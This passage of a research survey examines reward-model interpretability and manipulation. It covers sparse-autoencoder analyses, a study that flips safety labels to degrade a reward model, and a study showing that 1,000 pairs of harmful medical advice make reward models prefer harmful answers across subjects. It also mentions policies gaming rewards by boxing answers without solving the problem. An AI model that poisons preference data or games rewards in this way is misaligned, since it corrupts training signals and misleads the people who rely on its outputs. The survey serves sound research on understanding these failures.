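Part of the score therefore comes from pretraining rather than from raters. This is most likely because preference data contain very few comparisons between answers like "love" and "freedom". The loss hardly constrains how a reward model ranks such answers, so its ranking stays close to the pretrained language model's. Pretraining may matter much less when a reward model compares two explanations of how to convert a temperature, because raters have judged many pairs of explanations.

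The results also suggest that the score may track the probability a language model assigns to an answer, rather than the answer's quality. That would explain the reversal for the worst thing, since the language models' probabilities reverse in the same way. It might also explain why reward models overvalue common words, as Christian and colleagues reported in 2025.

### Taking the activations apart

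Comparing scores shows that something carried over from pretraining, but not what it is or where the network keeps it. One tool for finding out is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into parts that people can try to name. A single number in a network's state usually has a role in many unrelated things, so inspecting the numbers one at a time reveals little. The autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and describes each state as a sum of a few of them:

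state ≈ constant + Σ (strength of direction i × direction i)

Training adjusts the dictionary so that this sum matches the original state as closely as possible, while a limit on the number of active directions keeps the description sparse. Researchers then collect the passages in which a direction is most active, and a person or a language model labels the direction. Researchers call these directions "features", but "components" is a safer word here because they are parts of the network's state, not of the response.

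Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built such components into a reward model called SARM. It uses the first half of a Llama 3 model's layers, and a sparse autoencoder breaks the state at the end of the response into components. The score is the sum of the components' strengths, each multiplied by a learned weight. The autoencoder has 16 components for every number in the state, but fewer than 0.3% of them can be active at once, so each score is the sum of a fairly short list of contributions.

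GPT-4o labelled the components. One that it associated with calculations and programming has a weight of +0.00080, and one for ethical considerations has +0.00071. Components for offensive language and harmful advice have weights of −0.00083 and −0.00088. The passages only partly support these labels, which resemble reasons for and against a response. Those for ethical considerations include a stock closing line that invites further questions, and those for calculations include "Therefore, the answer is" followed by a boxed number. The former component may respond to a polite ending, and the latter to the format of a finished solution.

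To test whether a component affects the score, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of the component most closely associated with safe responses by a constant. The scores of safe responses to dangerous prompts rose, while those of all other responses hardly changed. The selectivity is interesting because the score is a weighted sum, so changing a weight was certain to have some effect. However, the comparison group mixed unsafe responses to dangerous prompts with responses to every other kind of prompt. If the scores of the unsafe responses also rose, the more numerous responses to other prompts could have hidden the increase.

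SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, slightly above the 71.8 of a larger, conventionally trained Skywork model. Replacing the autoencoder's learned directions with random ones before training lowered the score to 68.4. Since the autoencoder had learned its directions from a language model processing ordinary web text, pretraining seems to supply not only biases but also distinctions that help predict preferences.

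SARM's design forces the score to pass through the components, so it can't show what a standard reward model does. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, analysed standard ones. They trained reward models of 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related pairs and then trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 components on their activations. For each component they calculated

contrast = (activity in chosen responses − activity in rejected ones) / (activity in both + constant)

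GPT-4o rated the components with the largest contrasts on how closely they related to safety, and the researchers kept the 32 with the top rating. On a sample of 500 components, its ratings were identical to people's more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than two points out of five.

The component with the largest contrast shows how hard the labels are to interpret. GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. Yet its contrast was +0.59, so it was almost four times as active, or more, in chosen responses as in rejected ones. Perhaps responses that refuse harmful requests tend to mention the harm. If so, the component marks a subject that comes up in good refusals, and calling it a representation of harm would be misleading.

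Shi and colleagues then used the 32 components to find the preference pairs that most strongly favoured safety, reversed their labels, and trained new reward models. The table gives RewardBench accuracy for the 3-billion-parameter model with 5% of the labels reversed.

| How the researchers chose the labels to reverse | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None reversed | 94.9% | 89.1% |
| At random | 93.9% | 84.6% |
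| Largest gaps between the reward model's scores | 81.1% | 54.5% |
| The 32 components | 75.1% | 90.5% |

The components pick out the pairs from which a model learns about safety in particular. In the opposite test, removing the 4% of pairs that they ranked lowest raised safety accuracy to 96.5%. But this intervention changes the training data, not the activations, so it doesn't show that the original model's scores depend on these components. A search for phrases such as "I can't help with that" might also find many of the same pairs, and neither comparison method in the table tests this.

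### Complete solutions and good ones

In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) show how easily a surface feature can be mistaken for quality. They collected 2,000 attempts at reasoning problems, half of which had earned a high reward in reinforcement learning and half a low one. They ran these texts through Llama-3.1-8B, a language model rather than a reward model, and trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations. Researchers would face the same problem with a reward model.

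Together, the 16,384 components didn't separate good attempts from bad ones. The separation was 0.005 on a scale where 0 means the groups overlap and 1 means they are completely distinct. It rose to 0.79 when the researchers kept only the components that distinguished the two groups. Much of that rise follows from the selection, because the researchers measured the separation on the same texts they had used to choose the components.

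A classifier that counted words and short phrases, with no access to the network, could also tell good attempts from bad ones. Given one of each, it ranked the good one higher 83% of the time, or 75% on texts it was not trained on. Using only an attempt's length, whether it closed its reasoning section, and whether it put an answer in a box gave 70%. Of the good attempts, 99% had a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the bad ones. The median length was 1,211 words for good attempts and 453 for bad ones.

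Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the components mostly capture whether a solution is complete. That conclusion may be too specific, because the classifier did just as well after they removed the digits and the words that signal an answer. The 70% figure was also very uncertain, with a spread of 20 points. Whatever the classifier relied on was in the wording, so the components are not evidence that the network had evaluated the reasoning. Completeness is part of what makes a solution good, but a boxed answer is only a sign of completeness, and a policy can learn to box an answer without solving the problem.

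### Harmful advice in one subject

If a reward model has a general representation of good and bad responses, teaching it to prefer bad ones in one subject might change its preferences in others. Earlier research had found that language models trained on a narrow set of harmful examples can start behaving badly in general, which is called emergent misalignment. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) tested whether this also happens in two of Skywork's reward models, one based on Llama and one on Qwen.

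They took 1,000 questions about medicine and paired a sound answer to each with a plausible but harmful one, then labelled the harmful answer as chosen. In one pair, a parent asks what to do after a two-year-old's first seizure with a fever. The sound answer is that a doctor should see the child today, and the harmful one is that there is usually no need to rush to the emergency department. A second set of 1,000 pairs contained financial advice. As a control, they trained on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was labelled as chosen.

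The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which the Llama reward model scored the harmful answer higher. One language model wrote the training pairs and another wrote the test pairs, so the reward model could not succeed by recognising the first model's style.

| Subject of the test | Before training | After politeness | After harmful medical advice | After harmful financial advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
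| Medicine | 0 | 22 | 99 | 97 |
| Finance | 0 | 3 | 83 | 100 |
| Home safety | 0 | 11 | 100 | 100 |
| Law | 0 | 13 | 97 | 100 |
| Sports | 0 | 10 | 95 | 98 |
| Careers | 0 | 9 | 86 | 98 |
| Computer security | 0 | 6 | 86 | 98 |
| Relationships | 0 | 2 | 55 | 90 |
| Open-ended questions | 0.5 | 0.1 | 17 | 37 |

The preference spread to all seven other subjects, and the Qwen model gave similar results. The preference spread much less to eight open-ended questions from the earlier research on language models. Among these, the harmful answer won most often for a question about a husband and one about making a quick buck, and almost never for one about historical figures.

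Length and hedging explain little of this. In the medical training pairs, the harmful answers averaged 221 tokens and 5.8 hedging words, and the sound ones averaged 235 tokens and 5.9 hedging words. The financial pairs were almost as close. In the test pairs, the harmful answers were 3% shorter but contained more hedging words (3.4 compared with 2.6). A preference for short answers could have helped the harmful ones slightly, but hardly enough for them to win 88% to 98% of the pairs, and any preference for answers with less hedging would have counted against them.

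The control was less well balanced. Its politer answers were 29% longer and had 37% more hedging, and in 41% of pairs only the politer answer contained an exclamation mark. This imbalance may be why politeness training led the model to prefer harmful advice in 9.5% of the test pairs.

### How the order reversed

The score of a response depends on the angle between the network's final state and a fixed direction in the last layer:

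score = length of the state × length of the direction × cos(angle)

In the original Llama reward model, the average state for sound advice was at 77.9° to this direction, and the average state for harmful advice was at 92.8°. The states have a length of about 145 and the direction has a length of about 1, so these angles give scores of about 30 and −7. After training on harmful medical advice, the angles were 90.0° for sound advice and 89.0° for harmful advice, which give scores of about 0 and 2.6. The last layer barely changed.

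Politeness training brought the two angles almost as close together as harmful training did, with sound advice still slightly ahead, so most of the movement had nothing to do with harm. During the harmful training, the gap shrank by 70% in the first 10 of 63 steps, before the order reversed. A change of three or four degrees was then enough to put harmful advice first. This helps to explain why 1,000 pairs could overturn a preference that Skywork had trained with 26 million, though Puri and Prakash note that they haven't shown the narrowing to be necessary.

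### What could make a preference spread

The spread beyond medical questions is evidence that the reward model could already distinguish sound advice from harmful advice in many subjects. It would be hard to learn which home safety advice is dangerous from medical questions alone. Training probably reversed how the existing distinction affected the score, which is easier than learning a new one for each subject.

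That distinction is narrower than the one between good and bad. If training had reversed a general representation of quality, the model should also have started to prefer wrong answers to mathematics problems and false statements. After the medical training, its accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 78.1% to 75.4% in mathematics and from 84.4% to 76.7% in factual accuracy. On the safety questions, which concern harm directly, it fell from 96.3% to 85.3%. In each of these tests, the model has to choose the best of several responses, so a complete reversal would have pushed accuracy below chance. Puri and Prakash also conclude that the model learned something narrower than harmfulness in general.

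Tone could also explain some of the spread. Puri and Prakash note that their harmful answers are more reassuring than the sound ones, so the model may have learned to reward reassurance, which sounds much the same in medicine and law. They tried to limit such shortcuts by having half the harmful answers urge a dangerous action and the other half discourage a necessary one. Comparing the results for the two halves would help test this explanation, as would adding pairs in which the sound answer is the more reassuring one, such as telling a healthy person that a mole doesn't need surgery.

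Finally, all the test pairs came from the same recipe for writing questions, though a different language model followed it. People who read both answers carefully would presumably reject the harmful one in nearly every pair. The results would therefore have been the same, both before and after the training, whether the state represented which advice is harmful or which advice raters reject.
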